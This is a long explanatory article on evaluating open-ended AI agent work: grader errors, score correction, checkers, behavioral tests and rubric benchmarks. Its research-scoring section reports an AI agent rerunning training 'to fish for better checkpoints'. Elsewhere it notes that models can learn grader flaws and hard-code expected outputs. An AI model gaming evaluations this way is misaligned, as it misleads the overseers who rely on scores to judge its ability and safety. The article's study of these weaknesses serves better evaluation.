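# Evaluating Open-Ended Agent Work When Many Different Solutions Are Valid

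## Tasks with many right answers and the two errors a grader can make

For years, most tasks used to evaluate AI systems came with an answer key. A model picked one of four options, and a program compared its choice with the correct letter. Much of what people now ask AI systems to produce has no such key, such as a repaired program, a proof, a briefing paper or a completed expense claim. Competent people given the same request would produce different work. A grader has to accept good solutions that look nothing like the one they had in mind and reject poor ones that closely resemble it.

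### Four kinds of multiplicity

The mildest case is a single answer written in equivalent forms. Gupta and Joshi point out in *Checking the Checkers* (2026) that a program that compares strings of characters may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers, even though they are the same number. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote known correct answers without changing their mathematical meaning and ran them through four widely used answer checkers. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Adding a full stop or a line break after the number often caused a rejection.

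A task can also have one answer but several ways to reach it. In a proof, for example, the theorem is fixed but the argument can vary. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru et al., 2025) discusses a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad whose solution relies on a lemma about polynomials with two consecutive zero coefficients. A solver can prove the lemma with Rolle's theorem, from calculus, or with Descartes' rule, which counts changes of sign, and the marking scheme gives two points for either proof.

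Other tasks have several correct outputs that are not equivalent. Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026), in *How Correct Is Your Answer?*, use the request "Name three cities in Europe", for which Paris, Rome and Oslo are correct, as are Sofia, Zurich and Porto. Comparing the response with a stored answer does not work here, however lenient the comparison. The grader has to check a property instead, in this case that the response names three cities and that all are in Europe. *AutoCode*, a 2025 paper on setting programming problems, makes the same point about a problem that asks for any valid path through a network, where the checking program must test the path it receives.

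Other tasks have many acceptable answers that differ in quality. Two briefing papers on the same subject can both serve their purpose while one is plainly better. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) contrasts algorithms, which have one correct procedure, with design problems, which have many valid approaches, some better than others. Checking for a property is no longer enough to grade this work, because someone must also decide how good an answer must be to pass.

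These kinds often occur together, in proportions that vary by field. In code, different routes are very common, since many different programs behave identically and two engineers can fix the same bug in different places. Different correct outputs are also common. *CodeElo* (2025), a benchmark built on programming contests, reports that 30 of 100 randomly selected problems accept more than one output for the same input. In one of them, the contestant must copy one letter of a word over another so that the result has as few distinct rearrangements as possible. Given "abc", both "aac" and "cbc" are correct. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) had earlier estimated that about a quarter of the problems in its validation set accept multiple outputs, inferring this from cases where correct human programs had produced different outputs.

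In mathematics, grading a number or formula is difficult because the same answer can take equivalent forms, while grading a proof is difficult because there can be different routes to the result. In writing and open conversation, outputs differ mostly in quality, though there can also be different correct ones. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) checked this for a collection of user queries chosen as open-ended. Three people looked at each of 100 queries, and for 89 of them the majority agreed that several different answers could be similarly valid. This confirms that the collection is open-ended as intended, but it doesn't measure how common such queries are among everything people ask. Tasks carried out on a computer mostly vary in both route and output. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes them as having multiple valid paths and multiple valid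 outcomes.

### Agents, benchmarks and verdicts

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools over many steps. It runs a command or clicks a button, then uses the result to choose its next action. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, stress that graders therefore have a series of decisions and a changed environment to assess, rather than just the output that a plain model returns.

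A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a procedure for grading them, used to compare systems or follow one system over time. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, gives an agent real bug reports from popular Python projects. The agent edits the code, and the benchmark runs the project's tests. The fix is accepted if the tests that used to fail now pass and the others still pass.

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI developer Anthropic, defines useful terms for the steps that lead to each verdict. A task consists of instructions, a starting environment and criteria for success. The agent usually attempts the task several times, because results vary from run to run. Each attempt produces a transcript, which records everything the agent did and wrote, and an outcome, which is the state of the world at the end. If an agent writes "Your flight has been booked", that message is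 part of the transcript, while the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. A grader (a test suite, a program, a person or another AI model) examines some of this evidence and gives a verdict, and the benchmark score is the average of the verdicts.

Longer tasks often need finer grading than pass or fail. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) contains 108 computer tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim, which requires reading a tutorial, extracting the right amount from messy receipts, dealing with an email that arrives halfway through, and asking the user about an inconsistency. The benchmark awards partial credit at an average of about 27 checkpoints per task. It applies them all to the final state and ignores the order of the agent's steps, so that different routes count.

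A fault can enter at any of these steps, so Dong and colleagues argue that a score is the output of a pipeline, not a direct observation of ability. The website may have changed since the task was written, or the recording may lack a screenshot the grader needs. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reduces the requirements to two conditions. An agent should be able to succeed at the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, and the grader should give a positive verdict if and only if the agent succeeded. The two grading errors, passing a failed attempt and failing a successful one, are violations of the second condition.

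### False negatives and false positives

A valid solution does what the task asked, whether or not it resembles the task author's reference solution. A **false negative** is a valid solution that the grader rejects, and a **false positive** is an invalid solution that the grader accepts.

Anthropic describes a simple false negative in which a grader marked 96.12 wrong because the expected answer was 96.124991…. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) gives a subtler one, in which an AI model checking proofs rejected a valid proof for building a certain family of sets from closed intervals instead of the expected open ones, although both constructions give the same family. *OSWorld 2.0* gives an example of a false positive in a task that asks for the shortest walking route between some places. If the grader checks only that the route passes through them, a driving route gets full credit.

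False negatives often come from a narrow grader, which enforces details of a particular solution that the task did not require. Anthropic describes tasks that told the agent to write a script without saying where to save it, while the tests looked for the file in one particular place. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* sorts faulty tests similarly. Overly strict tests enforce details that the prompt never mentioned, and low-coverage tests check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix can pass.

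A broken task differs from a grader error because the instructions, the environment or the reference solution are defective, so no grader could give a fair verdict. Dong and colleagues found a task that asked the agent to work with the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery information. Zhu and colleagues use the terms more loosely and also count failures caused by impossible tasks as false negatives. This looser usage is harmless for measuring how far a score is off, but it makes it harder to decide what to repair.

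All of this assumes that somebody can tell which solutions are valid. In practice that means an audit, in which people or models with more time or more evidence recheck the grader's verdicts. The assumption is fairly safe for a program or a proof but less safe for an essay, since two careful readers may disagree about whether it is acceptable.

### What the errors do to a score

Let *p* be the true success rate, the share of attempts that are valid. Let *n* be the false-negative rate, the share of valid solutions that the grader rejects, and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of deficient solutions that it accepts. Valid attempts contribute p(1 − n) to the score and deficient ones contribute (1 − p)f, so

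observed score = p(1 − n) + (1 − p)f

Take a system that truly succeeds 80% of the time, and a grader with a false-negative rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Out of 100 attempts:

| | Valid | Deficient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts | 72 | 1 | 73 |
| Grader rejects | 8 | 19 | 27 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The benchmark score is 73%. As the bottom half of the table shows, this grader rejects only one valid solution in ten, yet 8 of its 27 rejections, about 30%, are mistakes. These two error rates are easy to confuse, and published audits do not always measure the same one. Dong and colleagues, for example, re-examined only attempts that a benchmark had scored as failures, which gives the share of those failures that were scored wrongly but not the false-positive rate.

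Rearranging the formula gives f + p(1 − n − f), so each point of real improvement raises the score by 1 − n − f points, here 0.85. A system that truly succeeds 60% of the time scores 56%, and one that succeeds 80% of the time scores 73%, so a real gain of 20 points appears as 17. A flawless system would score only 90%, and one that never produced a valid solution would still score 5%.

The two errors can raise or lower the score. They cancel when p equals f/(n + f), which is one third in this example. The same grader overstates the score of weaker systems, whose p is below that point, and understates the score of stronger ones above it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a more lenient grader, with a false-positive rate of 30% and a false-negative rate of 10%, which overstates the score of every system whose true rate is below 75%.

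If the error rates are known, one can undo the damage by solving for p:

p = (observed score − f) / (1 − n − f)

Lee and colleagues credit this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. The grader's error rates have to come from a sample that people have also graded. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, with the lenient grader above, it takes about 200 human-graded items to estimate the true rate with an interval ten points wide, even with unlimited test data.

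The correction fails if the grader's error rates differ between systems. Suppose a rival system truly succeeds 76% of the time, but its solutions look more like the reference, so the grader wrongly rejects only 4% of its valid work. With the same false-positive rate, it scores about 74%, one point ahead of a system that is really four points better. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case with biology questions, where two AI judges were much better at telling one model's right answers from its wrong ones than the other's. Applying one set of error rates to both models could then yield a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

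### Four ways of grading

*Running the work* means executing the program, checking the proof by machine, or inspecting the files and records that an agent left behind. Its advocates value a verdict that takes few resources to reach, is repeatable, and does not depend on how the solution looks.

*Written criteria* form a rubric, a list of things the work should contain or avoid, usually with weights. A grader marks each item as met or not met, which makes it possible to grade work that cannot be run like code, such as a report or a plan.

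In *expert review*, a specialist reads the whole piece and judges it much as they would a colleague's work. El Filali and Bedar rank expert annotation as the highest-quality form of human evaluation, but consider it too slow and expensive to run continuously.

*AI judges* are models that score work, fill in a rubric, or pick the better of two pieces. They can grade free-form work at a scale no panel of experts could, but their verdicts carry any biases the judging model has.

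Benchmarks often combine functional checks with AI judges. *OSWorld 2.0* uses functional checks wherever possible and leaves 11.53% of the total score to AI judges, which answer yes-or-no checklists.

Advocates of the four methods disagree about how often each one rejects valid work. Tests written around a single solution are most often blamed for this, but human and model graders also mark down unexpected solutions. Advocates also disagree about how much deficient work each method accepts, since a test suite covers only the cases someone thought of, and a fluent essay may win over a reader who checks nothing. Another dispute is whether quality can be divided into rubric items at all, because a report could satisfy every item and still be bad. The last disagreement is about training. A model may learn to satisfy the grader without doing the work, so a method that is good enough to measure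 a model may not be good enough to train one.

### What depends on the score

Benchmark scores are used to make practical decisions as well as to rank systems. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) lists deployment decisions, safety certifications and claims of regulatory compliance among the things that depend on them. OpenAI, which uses such results in its own release decisions, warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, the arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models using standardised protocols and tools, but El Filali and Bedar note that it gives little guidance on what such an evaluation should contain.

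Which error is worse depends on what the benchmark measures. False positives are worse when a company is deciding whether to trust an agent with customers' refunds. But when a government is testing whether a model can break into computer systems, a false negative makes the model look safer than it is. Faults elsewhere in the pipeline can have the same effect. The UK's AI Security Institute, which runs such tests, warns that bugs can stop an agent from solving a task it could otherwise solve, so the pass rate alone may understate its abilities. The institute therefore increasingly reads the transcripts as well.

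Developers also use many of the same graders in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The model can therefore learn the grader's errors.

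## The case for running the work and checking what it does

Running the work, or behavioral testing, grades the result regardless of how it was produced. Many older automatic measures instead graded how closely an output resembled a reference. ROUGE, a common measure for summaries, counts the words and phrases that an output shares with a reference text. El Filali and Bedar point out that a high ROUGE score guarantees similar wording but not factual accuracy. A good summary worded differently from the reference scores badly. Comparing a patch (a set of edits to a program) with the original programmer's patch has the same drawback. According to *Autonomous Code Review* (2026), SWE-bench relies on the project's tests instead and ignores how closely the edits match the original ones.

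The main argument for this approach is that nobody has to foresee the solution. A repair in an unexpected file passes if it makes the program behave correctly. The verdict also doesn't depend on anyone's taste. *GameEngineBench* (La, Jo and colleagues, 2026) regraded 1,210 pieces of code that agents had written for video games and got the same verdict every time.

Running tests also often takes little time or computing power. In *ScaleBox*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) processed 8,192 Python problems in about three and a half minutes on a single 64-core machine. Testing the game code took more work, and La and colleagues allowed up to an hour to build and test each submission, but no specialist had to read the code.

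It is easy to tell whether a test passed, because most test programs finish by returning an exit code, a number that signals success or failure. *SWE-Factory* (2025) reports that verdicts based on exit codes agreed with manual inspection for all 2,085 test logs its authors reviewed. The main risk is choosing the wrong things to test.

### Tests that a fix must turn from fail to pass

Software projects already produce much of the material for a grader. On GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code, a user reports a bug as an "issue". A developer then answers with a "pull request", a proposed set of edits that often includes new tests. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) outlines how researchers turned these records into SWE-bench Verified:

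1. They collected pull requests from open-source Python projects.
2. They kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue, and that changed at least one test file.
3. They ran the tests before and after the edits, and kept cases where at least one test went from failing to passing.
4. Software engineers removed tasks with vague issues or overly restrictive tests.

The original benchmark, *SWE-bench* (2023), had 2,294 problems from 12 projects, and the best model at the time solved 1.96% of them. Leading models now solve more than 80% of the cleaned-up Verified version, according to Anthropic.

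Each task has two groups of tests, and the agent sees neither. The *fail-to-pass* tests fail on the original code and pass after the developer's fix. They must fail at first because a test that already passed would also pass if the agent did nothing. The *pass-to-pass* tests pass both before and after the fix, and they catch repairs that break something else. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) notes that the benchmark gives a partial fix no more credit than no fix at all.

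OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) contains a good example and a bad one. In the good one, a function called kernS in SymPy, a Python library for algebra, crashed when given the text "(2*x)/(x-1)". The fail-to-pass test calls the function on that text and checks that the result equals 2x/(x − 1). Any working repair passes. (So would a patch that hard-coded the answer for this one piece of text, so accepting every valid fix is only half of what a test has to do.)

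The bad example comes from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that the library ignored a setting called "copy". The developers decided to retire the setting, and their test requires a warning whose wording they had settled in a discussion the agent cannot see. An agent that made the setting work would fail. Both tests run the code, but only the SymPy test checks the behavior the issue asked for. OpenAI's reviewers flagged 61.1% of the tasks they screened because their tests might reject valid fixes.

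A fail-to-pass test can also fail at the start for an uninformative reason. *SWE-Factory* describes tests that cannot run on the old code because they call a function that does not exist yet. This failure shows that the function is missing, but not that the test can distinguish correct behavior from incorrect behavior. If the issue does not name the function, the agent also has to guess its name.

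### Programs that accept any correct output

The SymPy test can compare the result with one stored answer because only one result is correct. Programming contests often set problems with several correct answers, and for these they use a *checker*, also called a special judge. *CodeContests+* (2025) describes this as a small program that takes the input, the contestant's output and a reference answer, and checks whether the output is correct.

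Suppose a task asks for an order in which to run three jobs, a, b and c, where a and b must both come before c. Two of the six possible orders, abc and bac, are valid. If the stored answer is abc, a grader that requires an exact match rejects bac, which is a false negative.

A checker can test the rule instead. This one looks for any job that comes after c when it should have come before:

```
def precedence_ok(order):
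    for first, later in [("a", "c"), ("b", "c")]:
        if later in order and first in order[order.index(later):]:
            return False
    return True
```

It accepts the two valid orders and rejects the other four. Unfortunately it also accepts an empty list, since a list without jobs has no jobs in the wrong order. For the same reason it accepts a, c, where b is missing, and it accepts a, a, b, c, where a runs twice. The task's author took it for granted that every job should run exactly once, and the checker has to test for that too:

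```
def valid(order):
    return sorted(order) == ["a", "b", "c"] and precedence_ok(order)
```

| Submitted list | Valid? | Exact match | Precedence only | Precedence and every job once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | Yes | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| b, a, c | Yes | **Reject** | Accept | Accept |
| a, c, b | No | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| a, c | No | Reject | **Accept** | Reject |
| a, a, b, c | No | Reject | **Accept** | Reject |
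| empty | No | Reject | **Accept** | Reject |

For three jobs, an evaluator could store both valid orders, but storing every valid order soon becomes impractical as the number of jobs grows. Ten jobs that must all precede an eleventh have 10! = 3,628,800 valid orders, although checking any one of them takes a fraction of a second. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* considered a compromise of accepting any output that some human solution had produced. This reduced false negatives but led to significantly more false positives.

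A checker often needs no reference answer. *Solvita* (2026), a system in which AI models write contest programs and the tests for them, instructs a model to write checkers that don't use one. If a problem has many answers, the checker tests the constraints. The suggested checks include whether the output is a valid permutation, which the first job checker didn't test. If the answer is unique, the checker computes it by brute force on small inputs. When the task is to find the *best* order, testing the constraints isn't enough, because the checker also needs a measure of how good the best order is.

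Zheng and colleagues used a model to classify 34,757 Python problems and found that exact matching could not grade 14.57% of them. About 78% of those had several valid outputs, and the rest involved decimal numbers that only had to be close enough. The 14.57% figure depends on the model's classifications, but the researchers also ran the problems' reference solutions through exact-match tests. Among the problems that needed a checker, 59.01% of these known correct solutions failed.

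Zheng and colleagues then had AI models write the missing checkers. Each checker had to accept the reference solution and reject empty or known wrong outputs. The second requirement would have exposed the flaw in the first job checker. On 27 difficult contest problems with human-written checkers for comparison, the models' checkers accepted 90% to 96% of correct submissions, but also 11% to 16% of incorrect ones. That is still much better than exact matching for problems of this type.

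### Properties and final states

Some properties should hold for every input, so a grader can check them without storing expected outputs. For example, two good file compression programs may produce different compressed files, but decompressing either one must give back the original. The grader can test this on thousands of generated files. It should also check that typical files get smaller, since a program that returned its input unchanged would pass the first test.

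For agents that operate a computer, the equivalent is to inspect the machine after the agent finishes. Anthropic describes two benchmarks that do this. WebArena gives agents tasks in a web browser. If a task changes data, such as placing an order, the grader checks the site's records for the order instead of relying on the confirmation page. OSWorld covers a whole operating system, and its scripts examine files, application settings, databases and parts of the screen. An agent could produce the same file using a menu, a keyboard shortcut or a command.

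Anthropic generalizes this into a principle of grading what the agent produced rather than the path it took. The company observes that agents regularly find valid approaches their designers had not anticipated, and that many teams are nevertheless tempted to require a particular sequence of actions.

Sometimes a step is part of the task, so checking only the final result is not enough. In Anthropic's example of a customer-service agent handling a refund, one grader checks that the refund went through and another checks that the agent verified the customer's identity. The refund record would look the same if the agent had skipped the identity check. Graders also need to check for side effects. If an agent has to delete one calendar entry, a grader that only confirms the entry is gone will also accept an agent that deleted the entire calendar. Pass-to-pass tests exist to catch this kind of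 unintended damage.

Even a final-state check can be too narrow. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in the benchmark τ2-bench after finding a loophole in the airline's policy. Anthropic considers this a better solution for the user, but an airline might disagree, and inspecting the booking database can't settle whose interests the agent should have served.

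### Mathematical answers and proofs

Comparing mathematical answers as text rejects many correct ones. A computer algebra system can instead subtract one answer from the other and check whether the difference simplifies to zero. For example, if the expected answer is x² − 1 and the model gives (x − 1)(x + 1), expanding the brackets shows that the two are equal. If simplification is inconclusive, the grader can substitute numbers for x. A clear disagreement at any point shows that the answers differ, while agreement at many random points is strong evidence that they are the same.

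No program can check equivalence perfectly. Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no algorithm can decide whether an expression equals zero for every expression in a class that includes sines, exponentials and absolute values. Answers to typical exam questions are far simpler than his worst cases, so graders more often have trouble with what the question means. If the task is to factor x² − 1, the answer "x² − 1" is equivalent to the expected one but still wrong. The fraction (x² − 1)/(x − 1) equals x + 1 except at x = 1, where the fraction is undefined, and whether that matters depends on the problem.

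When the task is to prove something, a proof checker can examine the argument itself. Lean, a widely used one, is a programming language in which people write both theorems and proofs as code. Here is the claim that n(n + 1) is even for every natural number n:

```
theorem product_even (n : ℕ) : Even (n * (n + 1))
```

One proof treats even and odd n separately. Another uses induction, showing that the claim holds for 0 and that if it holds for one number it holds for the next. A third cites a result already in Lean's library. A small core program, the kernel, checks that every step follows from Lean's rules and accepts all three. People need not have seen a proof before, or understand it, for the kernel to check it.

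A grader still has to confirm that the model has not altered the theorem or added assumptions, and to reject proofs containing "sorry", a keyword that lets programmers leave a gap to fill later. With these checks in place, a false positive is very unlikely unless the formal statement fails to capture the intended problem. If the task asked for a Lean proof, rejecting a correct argument in English is not a false negative. But if it asked for any proof, requiring Lean would reject a lot of good mathematics, because Lean does not fill in steps that a mathematician would consider obvious.

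### Building tests that do not favor one solution

Most software tasks have no formal statement, so the tests have to define success. *GameEngineBench* shows in unusual detail how to build them. It has 110 programming tasks from nine projects that use Unreal Engine 5, software for making video games. La and colleagues deleted the code behind working features and described the missing behavior, which the agent has to restore by writing new code. The reference solutions add a median of 389 lines, which leaves plenty of room for different designs.

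La and colleagues wrote the tests to check the described behavior, not the way the original code produced it. They mapped 1,032 of their 1,114 tests to particular requirements, which makes failures easier to interpret. Of the 821 submissions that ran but failed at least one test, 819 failed a test tied to a named requirement.

They also chose how much of the game to run for each requirement. For a character's health in an online game, a test of a single function can check the damage calculation, and a test in a small artificial world can check that the character loses health. To check whether another player sees the new value, the grader has to run a full session with a server and a client, which is a connected player's copy of the game. Of 348 submissions that passed every test confined to one copy of the game, 64 failed a test that checked a client and would otherwise have been false positives.

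To measure how well the tests detected faults, La and colleagues made *mutants*, copies of the reference solution with one deliberate fault each. Some did work at the wrong time, and others kept a function's outline but removed its contents. The tests rejected 550 of 567 mutants, or 97.0%. La and colleagues call this an upper bound because they had used the same mutants to find and repair weak tests. Mutants also can't be used to measure false negatives, where tests reject correct solutions, because every mutant is wrong by design.

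Two experts checked 195 graded submissions against the task descriptions for both kinds of error and upheld every verdict. If the submissions were independent, we could be fairly confident that the error rate was below about 1.5%. But they came from only 39 tasks, with five submissions each, and a faulty test could affect all five. By the same calculation, the share of tasks with wrong verdicts could be as high as about 7%. The experts also disagreed at first on three of the 30 submissions they both reviewed, partly because the task descriptions were ambiguous.

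*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses altered solutions to look for both kinds of error. First, a model writes additional tests for each task. It then looks for new tests that depend on details of the reference solution, such as the exact wording of an error message, and rewrites them more generally. Next, a model generates variants of the reference solution, and three AI models vote on whether each variant is equivalent to the original. *SWE-ABS* then loosens any test that rejects an equivalent variant and adds tests to catch any non-equivalent variants that pass.

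This method is sensible, but the votes that decide which variants are equivalent can be wrong. All the variants also start from the reference solution, so they are less likely to expose a test that would reject a completely different design.

### Scoring research by its results

Behavioral testing can even grade work that is supposed to be original. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) summarizes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a better way of training AI. For comparison, Epoch AI chose a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each received 3,000 hours of computing time on graphics processors and could try any method. Epoch AI tested whether models trained with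 the new method beat a strong existing baseline, and compared the gain with SDPO's.

A method that looked nothing like SDPO could therefore have received full marks. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. Epoch AI put the figure at 15% after comparing scores at similar training times and leaving out gains that did not count. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

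Owen and Bye had to check how the agents had obtained their scores, because both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives random variation more chances to produce a good result. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). The researchers excluded the resulting gains.

Newer models posed a different problem. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, but it had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and it built its method from a partial copy of SDPO. This hardly matters if the goal is better training, but Epoch AI wanted to measure invention, so how a model arrived at its method matters as much as how well the method works.

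Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page describes a benchmark that avoids this difficulty because the agent only has to improve a small language model. The agent has ten hours and one graphics processor, can use any method, and is scored on the improved model's performance on seven other benchmarks.

Scores like these can also reward work that surpasses the reference. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently models choose experiments on eight open-ended AI research problems, based on the computing time needed to match the best human expert's score on each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

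A pass mark would have hidden the size of that lead. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, found the same problem in ALE-Bench, which uses programming contests scored by points. The ten best agents have different contest scores, but they tie when the grader gives no extra credit for beating the median human, which nearly half of the runs do. Hu recommends giving better solutions more credit wherever a task produces a quantity, which keeps the advantages of running the work.

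### The objections

One objection is that somebody still has to turn the request into checks. Anthropic notes that two engineers can read the same specification and interpret unusual cases differently. A test suite settles such questions by adopting one reading, which the agent may have no way of knowing, as with the scikit-learn test. *GameEngineBench* needed no human or AI judgment to grade a submission, but creating the benchmark took a lot of judgment. AI models helped write the tests, another model looked for tests that were too strict, and two game developers reviewed every task.

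Defenders of behavioral testing can reply that this effort is worthwhile because it is needed only once per task. La and colleagues wrote tests for 110 tasks and used them on 1,210 submissions. They could also publish the tests for others to criticize, which is harder to do with a reviewer's intuition. This is a good reply, but a test with a mistaken assumption rejects every solution that breaks that assumption, whereas a tired human reviewer's mistakes are scattered.

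The need for checks also affects which tasks end up in benchmarks. *CodeElo* points out that checkers for contest problems are often unavailable and can be difficult to write, so it submitted solutions to the contest website and used the official verdicts. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) instead excluded every problem that needed a checker, which made the grading more consistent but removed the problems with several correct outputs. On a larger scale, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* argues that evaluations built on narrow, verifiable tasks leave out open-ended research. It instead asked the writers of unpublished papers to grade agents' attempts at the questions those papers address.

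Another objection is that some qualities do not show up when the work runs. Two patches can pass the same tests even if one is clear and the other is so tangled that the next programmer will have to rewrite it. *Autonomous Code Review* therefore treats passing hidden tests as a practical outcome, not a complete measure of whether an issue is resolved. More tests could check more of the code's behavior, but they would not measure readability. A program can measure proxies for readability, such as function length, but a model could shorten every function without making the code easier to follow.

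Advocates of behavioral testing can accept all of this and treat passing the tests as a minimum requirement, since the style of a patch matters little if the patch does not work. Anthropic's advice is close to this position. It recommends automatic checks wherever possible, and for code it usually combines tests of correctness with written criteria for quality. In its refund example, a program can confirm that the customer got the money back, but a model with a rubric judges whether the agent explained the resolution clearly and showed empathy.

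## The case for scoring against written criteria

A rubric lets a grader assess work that no program can check, such as the explanation a customer-service agent gives with a refund. The idea comes from education, where a teacher can mark an essay *holistically*, with one overall grade, or *analytically*, with separate marks for qualities such as structure and accuracy. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) also describes *atomic* rubrics, which reduce each criterion to a statement that is either true or false of the work.

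The main advantage of a rubric is that the expectations are written down before anyone starts grading. A list of unmet criteria shows what to fix in a report, which an expert's score of six out of ten does not. Other experts can also object to a particular criterion, as they can to a published test. A rubric can give partial credit to an analyst who got a valuation right but forgot to discuss the risks, whereas SWE-bench gives no credit for a partial fix.

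Rubrics also reduce the amount of expert time that grading requires. Specialists write down their standards once, and then less specialized people or AI models apply them to every submission. Some criteria can also be reused across tasks. For *FinProBench*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,723 documents written by professionals in 57 financial occupations. They had AI models extract the standards that at least 60% of the documents in an occupation met, which filters out individual writers' habits. They estimate that a new task can reuse 60% to 70% of its occupation's criteria, cutting the time to write a rubric from four hours to about 35 minutes.

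### How a rubric produces a score

Let *wᵢ* be the points attached to criterion *i*, and let *mᵢ* be 1 if the work meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. Faults carry negative points, so "meeting" one of those criteria means committing the fault. If *W* is the sum of the positive points alone, then

score = (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ) / W

Suppose a rubric for a medical question awards 6 points for advising emergency care and 4 for asking how long the symptoms have lasted, and deducts 5 for recommending an unsafe dose of a drug. *W*, the total of the positive points, is 10. An answer that does all three scores (6 + 4 − 5)/10, or 50%. An answer that only recommends the unsafe dose scores −50%, which some benchmarks raise to zero.

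Half marks seem generous for dangerous advice. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, calls this kind of scoring compensatory, because strengths in one place make up for failures in another. A larger deduction would help, but a sufficiently thorough answer could still outweigh it. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores 300 agent tasks on 2,159 rubric items, some checked by programs and some by an AI judge, and multiplies the result by a safety score. If the agent takes a forbidden action, such as a banned operation on a customer's account, the safety score and the total both become zero.

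### Physicians' criteria for medical answers

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, applies this method to medical conversations. According to The Decoder, OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries, and the conversations cover 26 specialties and 49 languages. *ClinConsensus* reports 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation. Each criterion covers a specific expectation, such as factual accuracy, following instructions or referring the patient for further care (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). An AI model marks each criterion as met or not met.

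A rubric should make it easier for experts to agree. To test this, OpenAI had several physicians mark the same answers against the same criteria, using 34 criteria that recur across HealthBench. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed the resulting 60,896 judgments and found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. OpenAI's own figures for agreement between physicians range from 55% to 75%, about the same as between physicians and the grading model.

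These figures are less reassuring once chance is taken into account. The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people marking at random at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases. Physicians using the rubric still disagreed well over half as often as that. Differences in strictness are not the main cause, since the identity of the physician explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, whereas genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Writing clearer cases might therefore help, although Borgohain and Mariathas caution that these problems account for only about 3% of the variation.

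A newer benchmark, HealthBench Professional, has 525 conversations in which clinicians ask for help with their own work. It adjusts scores for length, and *InclusionMed* (2026) notes that an answer's length can influence automated grading. This can happen with a rubric because a longer answer has more chances to mention something on the list.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* lists both benchmarks among the company's measures of progress in health. Models still score well below the maximum on the original, HealthBench. In August 2026 the Chinese developer Qwen reported scores of 60.2 for its model Qwen3.8-Max and 55.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These are percentages of the available points, so a score of 60 does not mean that 60% of the answers were good enough to give a patient.

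### A tree of criteria for replicating research

A research project can need hundreds of criteria, compared with about a dozen for a conversation. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 20 recent machine-learning papers and asked them to write code from scratch that reproduces each paper's results. Its rubrics have 8,316 criteria in total, arranged as trees. The top of each tree is the requirement that the agent has reproduced the paper's core contributions. Each contribution has its own branch, which divides into smaller requirements until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes.

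Only the smallest requirements get a direct pass or fail. Every branch receives the weighted average of the scores below it. For example, if a contribution has two parts with weights 3 and 1, and the agent scores 50% on the first and 100% on the second, the contribution scores (3 × 50% + 1 × 100%)/4, or 62.5%. A topic with 100 small criteria would far outweigh a topic with five in a flat list, but in a tree it counts only as much as its branch's weight allows.

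In *PaperBench*, Starace and colleagues also run each submission on a fresh machine before grading it, so the agent cannot simply write the expected numbers into a file. Some criteria concern whether the code appears correct, some whether it ran, and others whether the results match the paper being reproduced. Correct code earns credit even if it fails to run, so the scores can show progress long before any agent reproduces a whole paper.

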